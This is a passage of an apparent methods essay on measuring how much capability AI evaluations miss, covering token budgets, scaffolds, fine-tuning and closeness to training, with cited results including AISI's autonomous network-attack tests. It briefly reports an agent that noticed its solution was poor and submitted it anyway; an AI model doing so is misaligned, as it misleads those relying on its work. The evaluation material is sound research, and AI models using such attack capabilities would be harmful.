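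An evaluator should measure task length in the model's own steps or tokens where possible. METR's time horizon instead measures length by the time a skilled person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR (2026) stresses that this is not how long the model can work on its own. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

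### Automatic checking

Whether a program can grade the task is the easiest feature to rate, because the evaluator has the grader. METR points out that anything a program can grade can become an RL environment, so a developer could have trained on such a task, though it may not have. The lack of a simple check is weaker evidence than it used to be that a task is far from training, because some environments use another language model to grade attempts against a written list of criteria.

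The same task can be close to training under one grader and further away under another. In METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an agent's code for a small set of real software tasks often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. A developer can easily train a model to pass tests, but as one lab researcher told Barber and Denain, many solutions may pass while only some are well designed. An evaluator who scores code by review should therefore rate the task as further from training than an evaluator who runs tests would. METR's result doesn't show how much of the shortfall was elicitation error.

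It also matters whether the model can check its own progress during the run. A task may have a good grader that runs only at the end, which gives the developer a training signal, but the model has to judge for itself whether it is on the right path. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, reports that performance was much lower on less structured, "messier" tasks.

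### Role

People mostly use chat models interactively. According to Anthropic's *Economic Research* page, users were learning, refining a piece of work or getting feedback in just over half of Claude.ai conversations. In API traffic, automated use was more common.

Even agents that do a lot of work may have people nearby. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from the same study that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, which they don't get in an evaluation without a user.

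These figures describe how people use models, which may be quite different from RL training, and Anthropic's employees are not typical users. Barber and Denain found growing interest in tasks where the agent and a user exchange several messages, which suggests that many existing tasks give the model one instruction and leave it to finish. A coding agent is therefore probably used to working alone, at least when the job has a clear end. It is less likely to have practised working alone without one, or acting in a role that its developer discourages. The evidence on role is the weakest of the five, so the rating for role should be the most tentative.

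### Asking the developer

A direct answer from the developer could replace much of this inference. Some developers answer such questions, as OpenAI did when METR sent it a checklist before GPT-5's release.

Evaluators learn more from asking a developer specific questions than general ones. If an evaluator asks whether the developer trained its model on cybersecurity, the answer may be yes even if the training included only a few quiz questions. The evaluator could instead ask whether the model practised attacking networks of several machines, and roughly what share of its RL attempts involved this. The evaluator could also ask how many tokens the longest attempts used, what format the model used for its commands, and whether any training task came from the benchmark.

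A developer may refuse to answer for commercial reasons. If it does answer, it may want its model to look safe or capable, and outsiders can seldom check what it says. Still, a precise written answer is harder to explain away later if it turns out to be false. The question about command format should be easy to answer, since the answer reveals little, and it could prevent a serious mistake in the scaffold.

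### Three tasks rated

The table below applies the checklist to three tasks: repairing a bug in a Python repository, carrying out a 32-step attack on a simulated network, and running a simulated shop like the one in Vending-Bench. The ratings are the author's judgement, made in October 2026 with a leading developer of coding agents in mind. Another evaluator could reasonably change several of them by one level.

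| Feature | Python bug | Network attack | Simulated shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Close | Middling | Far |
| Tools and interface | Close | Close | Middling |
| Length of run | Close | Far | Far |
| Automatic checking | Close | Middling | Middling |
| Role | Close | Far | Far |
| Overall | Close | Middling | Far |

The bug is the easiest task to rate because it matches, in almost every respect, the first environment that Barber and Denain describe. It would be further from the lab's training if the repository relied on an obscure tool, or if people reviewed the code instead of running tests.

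The network attack has a lot in common with ordinary programming, since the agent uses a command line, reads code and writes scripts. But Barber and Denain's examples of environments include no attacks on networks, and the job is long, with 32 steps that build on one another and may each take many commands. A program can record how far the agent got, although the agent itself may lack evidence about whether a line of attack will work. Role is far because the agent works alone as an attacker, and developers train their released models to refuse much of this work. If the developer supplies a version that doesn't refuse, role becomes middling. The rating for kind of work is the least certain in this column, because a developer that takes cyber risks seriously may have trained on similar tasks without saying so.

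The shop is somewhat related to the office tasks that labs buy, but updating a customer record is a small part of running a business. The other ratings reflect that its tools are uncommon, its runs are very long, the score comes only at the end, and there is no user for the model to help.

A familiar feature can partly make up for an unfamiliar one, so the overall rating is not an average. The attack is rated middling despite two "far" ratings because the agent can use well-practised coding skills at most steps. The shop has no feature close enough to help in the same way.

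### Long tasks can be familiar, and short ones unusual

The shop task is both long and unusual, so a poor result doesn't show whether length or unfamiliarity was responsible. MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR and released in June 2026, separates them by using very long tasks that involve a familiar kind of work.

As Epoch AI explains, the model has to rebuild an existing command-line program without seeing its source code. It can run the original any number of times, read the documentation and look at example tests. A simple scaffold gives it a command line and a file editor, and condenses the earlier part of the run when the context window fills up. The model can score its code against the visible tests at any time. The final score also depends on hidden tests, which make up about 34% of all tests on average, and the model solves a task only if its program reproduces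 the original's output exactly on every test.

The tasks are much larger than fixing a single bug. The leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens per attempt, 400 times what a typical Vending-Bench run uses. One of the 25 target programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* page reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, just short of the benchmark's standard for a solved task. Another run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

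*Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes the finding that models produced at least one perfect version of 17 of the benchmark's 25 programs, and a version that passed over 99% of tests for four more. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.7, had a solve rate of 56%.

These scores also limit how large the elicitation error can be. No score can exceed 100%, so

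E ≤ 100 − S

whatever the effort e. On gotree, if we count the share of tests passed, there is almost no room for elicitation error. On the benchmark as a whole, a score of 56% leaves room for up to 44 points. MirrorCode therefore shows that elicitation error can be small on some very long tasks, but not that it is small on all of them.

Length may do so little harm here because the task is so precisely specified. Tom Adamczewski, who leads the project, said in Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that this lets models track their progress and keep going for many times the length of their context window. In the checklist's terms, very good automatic checking makes up for a very long run.

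A reader of *The Epoch Brief* commented that the programs are mostly collections of standard functions, with plenty of examples of each in the training data. On this view, a MirrorCode task is hundreds of short, familiar tasks in a row, and 56% is a poor result under such ideal conditions. The reader may underrate the work of designing a whole program, but the comment is useful for judging the length feature. A long run that divides into separate, checkable pieces is closer to training than one in which an early mistake can spoil the rest.

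Caution is also warranted because the estimates of human time are guesses, as Adamczewski himself says, and because the target programs are open source, so models may have seen the original code in pretraining. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed to rebuild others that did. It concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results but cannot rule out that it helped.

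Short tasks can also be unusual. In 2025 METR compared time horizons in several domains, including maths contests, scientific questions, computer use, driving and simulated robotics. In January 2026 it said that horizons for maths were fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. If a model could do software tasks that take a person an hour, its horizon on a visual interface would be between 36 and 90 seconds, so it would fail more often than not at a form that takes a person two minutes to click through.

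METR gives poor perception as one reason for the gap. That looks more like a missing skill than elicitation error, so the comparison is not evidence that evaluators under-elicit models on visual tasks. It does show that evaluators can't rate a task as close to a lab's training just because it is short. The main results on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, but METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

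### Why a rating expires

Developers keep adding new kinds of task to their training. They started with maths and coding, then added computer use and office work, and Barber and Denain expected the mix of tasks to look quite different within a year. METR's estimate of a 40 to 100 times gap for visual computer use dates from 2025, before much of this newer training could have had an effect, so the gap may have changed since.

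Labs' training on cybersecurity is harder to judge from outside. Clark describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI was testing two models, with their refusals reduced, on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym. A developer that can run and score such tests can also train on them. That is a reason to check the network attack's rating before using it again, though it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them.

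Publishing a benchmark can also bring its tasks closer to a lab's training. Epoch AI has released its scaffold and 22 of the 25 MirrorCode programs. The released programs make up 132 tasks across six programming languages, and any developer can now train models on them. Epoch AI kept the other three programs private. If a model does much better on the public programs than on private ones of similar difficulty, it was probably trained on the public ones.

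A rising score alone doesn't prove that a task has moved closer to a lab's training. Clark also reports that in Anthropic's tests with a four-legged robot, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks at all in August 2025, and by May 2026 Opus 4.7 completed all but one in under ten minutes. Anthropic said it had made no concerted effort to improve robotics and credited general scaling. If that's right, the models became much better at tasks that were still far from their training.

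Evaluators should therefore record the date and the model's name with each rating, and review the rating whenever the developer releases a new model. The rating may not apply to another company's model either, although sellers often offer the same environment to several labs. An outdated "far" usually makes an evaluator too cautious, because the score may now be closer to the model's ability than the rating suggests. An outdated "close" is more dangerous, because the evaluator may trust a score that is no longer reliable. Outdated "close" ratings are probably rarer, but they could occur in maths, where one of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought demand for training tasks might be shrinking.

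## Measuring the shortfall by raising the token budget

A closeness rating only predicts how large the elicitation error might be. An evaluator can measure part of the error by giving the model more tokens and seeing how much its score rises. This is usually the easiest kind of elicitation to try because it needs no new prompts or tools. It also catches the common mistake of ending a run before the model has finished.

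### From long runs to a curve

The evaluator sets a token budget well above the usual one, runs each task several times, and records how many tokens the model had used when it first gave a correct answer. These records are enough to work out the score at every smaller budget. If a model solved a task after 3 million tokens, the run counts as a failure at 1 million and as a success at 5 million. The cumulative success curve shows the share of runs that had succeeded by each point:

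y(t) = (number of runs solved within t tokens) ÷ (number of runs)

Evaluators usually draw this curve on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase in tokens takes up the same width. If it is still climbing at the cap, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model could do with more tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from AISI, measure the growth at the cap as

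g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] ÷ log₁₀ 2

which gives percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that solves 60% of tasks by 5 million tokens and 63% by a cap of 10 million has a g of 3 ÷ 0.301, or about 10. The study treats a curve as having levelled off when g is below 1.

That threshold is only 0.3 points over the last doubling. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, two late successes out of 500 runs are enough to cross it. With 12 tasks, a single late success out of 60 runs gives a g of about 5.5. An evaluator should report the number of late successes next to g, because a curve may seem to be climbing only because of one lucky run.

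If the effort e consists only of extra tokens, the elicitation error is the score at the larger budget minus the score at the usual one. This difference leaves out any gain from a better scaffold or fine-tuning.

Estimating performance at small budgets from the early part of long runs can exaggerate this difference. METR (2026) notes that this method gives the same results as separate runs at each budget only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on how many tokens it expects to have. An agent that expects 10 million tokens may use the first million to explore, when it would have gone straight for an answer if it had expected only one million. METR recommends telling agents their budget, though it says the size of this effect is unclear.

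The curve also can't fall on pass/fail tasks, because a correct answer still counts if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in runs without feedback, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro.

### Large budgets on five benchmarks

The main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All ran in the same simple scaffold, which replaced older parts of the run with a summary once the text passed 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers to each task, but the run ended early if it kept submitting essentially the same answer.

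McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times under each of two feedback conditions. In one, they told the model only that its answer had been saved. In the other, they told it whether the answer was correct and stopped the run at the first correct answer. For HealthBench, which has no single correct answer, they instead told the model how many points it had scored.

The table below compares the score at the token budget typical of published evaluations with the score at the study's cap. The gains are averages over the six models, with both feedback conditions combined.

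| Benchmark | Task | Number of tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changing code in real software projects | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Varied jobs on a command line | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| HealthBench | Difficult medical conversations | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
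| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many subjects | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |

McFadyen and colleagues don't define the ± figures, but these are most likely standard deviations between models. They can't be standard errors of the average, because the average gain on SWE-Bench Pro is 0.27 ± 0.31 before rounding. A cumulative score never falls, so no model's gain can be negative, and the standard error of non-negative numbers can't be larger than their average.

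If the ± does show the spread between models, some models gained about 20 points on FrontierMath and others gained almost nothing. This would fit the curves, where the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early while the later ones generally kept improving. An evaluator who keeps an old budget for a new model may therefore miss more ability each year. Newer models climbed more steeply than older ones on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but hardly more steeply on Humanity's Last Exam or SWE-Bench Pro.

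### Do the gains follow closeness to training?

Two of the small gains, on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, are roughly what the closeness claim predicts. SWE-Bench Pro tests repairs to real software, which is about as close to a leading lab's training as a task can be. HealthBench, which OpenAI created, tests replies to health questions, which are ordinary work for a chat assistant. On both benchmarks, the usual token budget already elicited nearly all the performance that raising it could.

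Mathematics doesn't fit this pattern. It was among the first subjects for which labs bought training environments, and a program can check the answers, yet FrontierMath scores rose by 11.7 points with a larger token budget. The test used only 12 public problems, so the average gain was less than one and a half problems. McFadyen and colleagues note that newer models may also have trained on some of these problems. But memorisation is unlikely to explain successes that came after a million tokens, because it should mainly help a model to answer quickly.

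A more serious difficulty is that the comparison starts from a different place on each benchmark. Going from the typical budget to the cap multiplies the tokens by 1.4 on TerminalBench, 1.9 on SWE-Bench Pro, 10 on FrontierMath, 78 on Humanity's Last Exam and 625 on HealthBench. If we divide each gain by the number of tenfold increases it covers, we get a different picture:

| Benchmark | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
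|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 0.1 |

By this measure, TerminalBench is much more like FrontierMath than like SWE-Bench Pro. All six models' scores on it were still rising at the 10-million-token cap. These rates are rough because they come from different parts of nonlinear curves, but they suggest that the 1.3-point gain was small mainly because the budget rose so little.

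The typical budgets are also rough estimates. TerminalBench limits the time per task, not the tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues estimated how many tokens their own runs had used by the time limit. The estimates ranged from about 1 million to 7.3 million tokens, and they measured the gain from the 7.3 million figure. Testers whose budgets are nearer 1 million would miss more. Others often can't tell how much those testers missed, because 42 of the 61 published sources the study reviewed gave no token limit.

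A fairer test compares subjects over the same range. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but doesn't say whether this is a relative increase or percentage points. It also reports an improvement of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam between 1 million and 5 million tokens. That figure can't mean points if it comes from the same runs, because the average gain all the way from 64,000 tokens was only 11.9 points. The software figure is therefore probably relative as well.

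At the caps, the models solved about two thirds of the tasks on each software benchmark. A 25% relative rise to that level implies a starting score of about 53% and a gain of roughly 13 points. Scores on FrontierMath rose 11.7 points over the same range. So with a budget of 1 million tokens, elicitation error was about as large on familiar software tasks as on expert mathematics.

So the small software gains in the study mostly reflect the generous budgets that testers of coding agents already allow. This supports a weaker version of the closeness claim. Many people have worked on testing familiar tasks, so an evaluator who copies their settings will probably avoid a large error. But a task's familiarity does not reduce the error if the evaluator sets a tight budget.

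Some of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam may not be elicitation. The gain was 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points without that feedback. People who ask hard questions usually have no answer key, so the lower figure better reflects the gain a user would see. On FrontierMath, feedback made almost no difference (11.9 against 11.4 points).

### Cyberattacks need long runs

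The study also drew on earlier AISI tests of attacks on computer systems. One set has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Ten models had up to 50 million tokens for each attempt, and all ten models' scores were still rising at that cap.

AISI and the security company Irregular first reported the pattern in March 2026. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Models from before November 2025 gained less. With the 50 million limit, an average run cost around $10 and none cost more than $60, so a tight budget saves little on a single run, though the cost adds up over many tasks and repeats.

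The Last Ones is a much longer test. It involves a network attack, a kind of task rated in the previous section as moderately close to a lab's training. The model starts with access to a simulated company network and has to steal data from a protected database. This takes 32 steps, including finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and moving between machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

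No model that AISI tested finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Both would presumably have scored zero under a cap of 10 million, so the elicitation error on completed attacks would have been about 60 percentage points for Mythos Preview and 30 for GPT-5.5. This is the clearest case of a token budget hiding a dangerous ability, although an evaluator who counted completed steps would have seen signs of it earlier.

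Other evaluators now use the same limit. The US standards institute NIST gave Kimi K3, an open-weight model, ten attempts with 100 million tokens each. It finished once and reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models averaged 28.5. AISI thinks results would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, so even these scores may be too low.

A low cap can still be useful for comparing models. AISI deliberately allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks growth in the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, and says that this understates what they can do. With a higher cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can no longer use the tasks to distinguish them. For frontier models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the estimated 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14, but the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation because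 the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours.

### Why a fixed cap hits long tasks hardest

Long tasks should need more tokens, and AISI has tried to estimate how many. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, it took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared that number with the time a skilled person would need. The result was a power law:

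N = a × hᵇ

Here N is the number of tokens, h is the number of hours the task takes a person, a is the number of tokens a one-hour task needs, and b is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs between 5 and 10 times as many tokens.

A fixed cap B cuts off every task for which N is greater than B. Suppose that a one-hour task needs at least 2 million tokens and that b is 1. A cap of 10 million tokens per task is then five times what the model needs for the one-hour task, exactly enough for a five-hour task, and a quarter of what it needs for a 20-hour task. The model will fail the 20-hour task however capable it is. The cap alone makes the model look unable to do tasks longer than five hours.

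The Last Ones fits AISI's formula reasonably well. If a 20-hour attack needs 30 million tokens, a one-hour task should need between 1.5 million and 3.7 million, and AISI says an hour-long task takes millions. AISI also says that a week's work takes billions of tokens, but this is more than its formula gives. Even with b at its highest value of 1, a 40-hour week needs 40 times as many tokens as an hour, so if an hour needs 3 million, a week needs only 120 million.

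The newest models don't fit the pattern on some tasks. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's cyber tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, within a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. At 2 million tokens an hour, an eight-hour task should have needed between 8 million and 16 million. AISI warned that the minimum might change as models improve, and these results suggest that it has fallen a lot for some kinds of task.

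Selection may also affect the estimate, which includes only tasks that some agent solved. The lowest token count among successful runs depends partly on how many agents tried the task and how large their token budgets were. The full analysis is still unpublished.

Human time is a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use on an individual task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compares experts' difficulty ratings with the tokens that agents used on 500 software tasks, and finds a rank correlation of only 0.32. About 7% of the tasks that experts thought would take less than 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they thought would take over an hour. This doesn't contradict AISI's power law, because most of these tasks take a person between a few minutes and a few hours, while the law covers a much wider range and counts only the successes that used the fewest tokens.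 The power law may help an evaluator choose a token budget for a set of long tasks, but not for an individual task.

It would be more sensible to let the budget grow with the length of the task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for the rising cost of running models. Models may be doing larger tasks, or they may be using more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task. As tasks get longer, a fixed cap allows less compute relative to that human cost. An evaluator who allowed 5 million tokens per hour of human time would give a 20-hour attack 100 million tokens, the budget AISI used for The Last Ones.

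### When more tokens don't help

Running out of tokens doesn't prove that a model would have done better with more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that regularly reached its token limit on Cybench, another set of hacking tasks. A much higher limit made almost no difference to its success rate, so the model was probably spending its tokens on approaches that weren't working. Counting the runs that reach the limit is therefore a poor substitute for plotting success rate against token budget.

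A flat curve can also make the shortfall look smaller than it is. On SWE-Bench Pro, very few runs reached the token cap. Without feedback, only 8% did, and the other 92% ended because the model kept repeating its answer. A larger budget could have affected only the runs that reached the cap. The flat curve shows that extra tokens had stopped helping with this scaffold, but another scaffold might have kept the models working.

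Extra tokens seem to help most when the agent can discover its mistakes. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares Cybench with BOTS v1, where an agent investigates attacks by searching security records. Scores on Cybench rose with spending, because agents had more chances to try commands and recover from errors. On BOTS v1, higher spending didn't reliably raise scores, and the extra money often went on more searches after the agent had missed the crucial evidence.

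This makes it harder to predict elicitation error from closeness. A task that a program can check is easier to train on, which should make the error smaller. But clear feedback also lets a model turn extra tokens into extra successes, which makes the error larger if the budget is tight. Coding tasks offer both automatic checking and clear feedback. Scores on HealthBench may have risen so little because the model couldn't check its advice, rather than because its developer had already trained it so well on medical questions.

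Extra tokens may also help more when split across several fresh attempts than when used in one long one. McFadyen and colleagues divided the token budget for one run at the cap among ten shorter runs and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run (%) | Ten shorter runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 |
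| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7 | 60.6 |
| HealthBench | 50.1 | 78.4 |

HealthBench, which had barely changed with longer runs, rose by 28 points. For this test, a conversation counted as solved if its score reached 0.38, the median. A language model assigned the scores, which were noisy. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the noise cancels out on average, but taking the best of ten noisy scores favours those that are high by chance, so some of this gain may not be real. A user also benefits from ten attempts only if they can tell which one is right, which is easy for code with tests but hard for medical advice.

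*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) finds that agents kept producing better solutions as their token budgets grew on all four benchmarks of open-ended work tested. After fast early improvement, each tenfold increase helped less, until starting a new session was a better use of tokens than continuing the same one. An evaluator with a large budget should therefore try both long runs and repeated ones before deciding that a score has levelled off.

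The full procedure can use a lot of tokens. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues describe an evaluation with 107 tasks, five runs of each and 50 million tokens per run, which could use nearly 27 billion tokens. To find a method that needs fewer, they studied each task separately. For a given task, the successful runs tend to need similar numbers of tokens, so the chance of success rises steeply around a particular budget. The smooth curve for a whole benchmark comes from adding up many of these steep rises.

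Because of this, they could distinguish successive generations of models from 20 runs that ended at 1 million tokens. Predicting a score at 50 million is harder, because new models solve tasks that earlier ones never solved, and older models' results are little help in predicting which ones. An evaluator making a rule-out claim about a long and dangerous task still has to do the long runs.

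## Measuring the shortfall by changing the scaffold or fine-tuning

A larger token budget won't help much if the scaffold keeps erasing what the agent has learned, or if the model refuses the task. To measure how much ability such problems hide, an evaluator has to change the scaffold or fine-tune the model. Both take more work than raising the token budget, and both make it easier for evaluators to fool themselves, because the natural way to work is to keep making changes until the score goes up.

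### How the two experiments work

A scaffold experiment starts with a baseline, which is the model's score in the scaffold the evaluator would normally use. The evaluator reads the transcripts of failed runs, changes whatever seems to hold the model back, such as the instructions, the tools or the way the scaffold handles a long history, and runs the tests again. Everything else should stay the same, including the token budget and the company that hosts the model. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the open-weight model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on a set of hard science questions through some hosts and below 40% through others. An evaluator who switched hosts and scaffolds together could mistake a host's fault for a weakness in the old scaffold.

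This experiment usually needs only ordinary API access to the model. The main costs are staff time and repeated runs. Short tasks are cheap to repeat, but each run through the ARC-AGI-3 games discussed below cost about $17,000 to $50,000.

To fine-tune a model, the evaluator needs either examples of good work for it to imitate (supervised fine-tuning) or tasks and a grader (RL). Either way, the evaluator must have the weights or use the developer's fine-tuning service. Such a service can be restrictive. OpenAI's offered only supervised fine-tuning when METR used it for a study in 2024, and METR thought that full access to the weights might have given substantially stronger results. Fine-tuning can cost almost nothing for a few demonstrations on a small model, or millions of dollars for a large RL run.

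Barnes's advice to elicit on one set of tasks and take the score from another applies to both experiments. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 scaffolds on the same 50 tasks, and all 20 are equally good, with a 40% chance of success on each task. Chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of

√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points. The best of 20 such scores is typically about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, so the winning scaffold would score about 53%. The evaluator would then report an elicitation error of 13 points that doesn't exist. On 50 new tasks, the winner would probably fall back to about 40%. Fine-tuning adds the risk that the model simply memorises the answers to the tasks it trained on.

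METR's guidelines tell evaluators to work through the most important causes of failure on the development set, but to leave uncorrected any real failures that remain at test time. UK AISI's protocol also calls for a pilot study and for care to avoid two opposite problems. If test answers leak into the development set, the final score will be too high. If the two sets differ too much, improvements on the development set may not carry over to the test set, and the evaluator will underestimate the elicitation error. The second problem is likely to be worse for unusual tasks, because there are fewer similar ones to practise on.

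### An early measurement with GPT-4

In a 2024 study, METR tested how much an outside group could improve a model's performance after the developer had finished its own post-training. METR put together 195 tasks in 12 families, including repairing broken servers, answering questions that need web research and making rough numerical estimates. It had not used any of them to develop its agents. Each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task, by which point scores had levelled off.

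The first agent was the pretrained version of GPT-4 in a basic scaffold that could run commands and Python code. METR then replaced the model with two post-trained versions, one after the other. It kept the later version, from June 2023, and added tools to the scaffold for browsing, vision, file editing and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate scaffold, GPT-4 proposed eight actions at every step and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose one.

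| Agent | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-4, basic scaffold | 5 ± 2 |
| Post-trained GPT-4, basic scaffold | 30 ± 6 |
| Post-trained GPT-4, most elaborate scaffold | 38 ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training added about 25 points, roughly as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. METR's own improvements added 8 points, a gain that was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent.

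Making a scaffold worse is easier than improving it. METR also tried two agents based on the open-source projects AutoGPT and LangChain, and both did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model.

The study's weaknesses could bias its results in either direction. METR chose tasks it expected to be moderately easy for these agents, which tends to exaggerate the differences between them, and it spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model. But it left out many obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning GPT-4 on human demonstrations of the tasks. Question answering and reasoning also made up 61% of the total weight. METR suggested that more dangerous abilities might be further from what OpenAI had already optimised for, and so leave more room for easy improvements. This is the closeness claim, which the study wasn't designed to test.

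### Scaffolds for fixing bugs

Results on SWE-bench Verified suggest that closeness to training is not enough to prevent elicitation error. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the benchmark's 500 problems from Python projects as mostly simple bug fixes in familiar open-source code. Yet Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the scaffold changed the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up such a test, especially for weaker models.

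Chance explains only a small part of this difference. The Decoder reproduces a chart of each model's scores in three scaffolds, which range from roughly 55% to 72%. If the three scaffolds were equally good, the best and worst scores would differ by at most about 4 points on average with 500 tasks. The reported difference of "up to 11 points" is between the worst scaffold and the best, so an evaluator who had picked the middle one would have had a smaller error, and one who had picked the best would have gained nothing by switching.

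Prompt wording alone seems to matter much less on simple questions. Epoch AI varied the prompt and sampling settings for OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, the set of science questions on which GLM-4.6's scores differed so much between hosts. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which was not a statistically significant difference with only 198 questions. Evaluators can make more mistakes with an agent, because the scaffold also determines which tools it has and what it can remember.

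Evaluators can reduce the risk by giving a model the tools it probably trained with. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a simple scaffold that provides a command line and two file-editing tools, one modeled on Anthropic's and the other on OpenAI's, and reminds the model of its remaining token budget after each turn. Epoch AI says that scores rose significantly when it introduced this setup in February 2026, but it also upgraded the test environments and raised the token limits at the same time, so the rise can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

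Epoch AI recommends using developers' own products, such as Claude Code, to assess frontier capabilities, and simpler, standardised scaffolds to compare models. Developers have put a lot of effort into these products, and METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether they work better than other scaffolds. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It also ran GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and in Triframe, which METR first built for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several propose actions and others rate the proposals.

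METR found no significant difference in time horizon between scaffolds for either model. When it resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. METR also raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens in case it needed more, but this barely changed the preliminary estimate.

Some of the failures look like assistant habits. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan to the end, noticed that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. On a task that limited how often the agent could query a function, it repeatedly used up most of its queries in an automated script that didn't print the answers. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively, often checking on the agent's work,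 whereas its tests have no user. So although the products' tools were close to the models' training, the role they gave the model may have been further from it.

METR may have slightly underestimated the products. It thinks small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could have helped moderately. It also thinks a version of GPT-5 specialised for Codex might have done better in it. But it had seen no major improvement in earlier trials with other models.

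The two sets of results are compatible. Epoch AI's figures show how much a poor scaffold can lower a model's score on a familiar task, and METR's suggest that a competent simple scaffold already elicits about as much as an elaborate one. So on familiar tasks, evaluators should mainly check that the scaffold isn't limiting the model's performance.

### One model and two ways to remember

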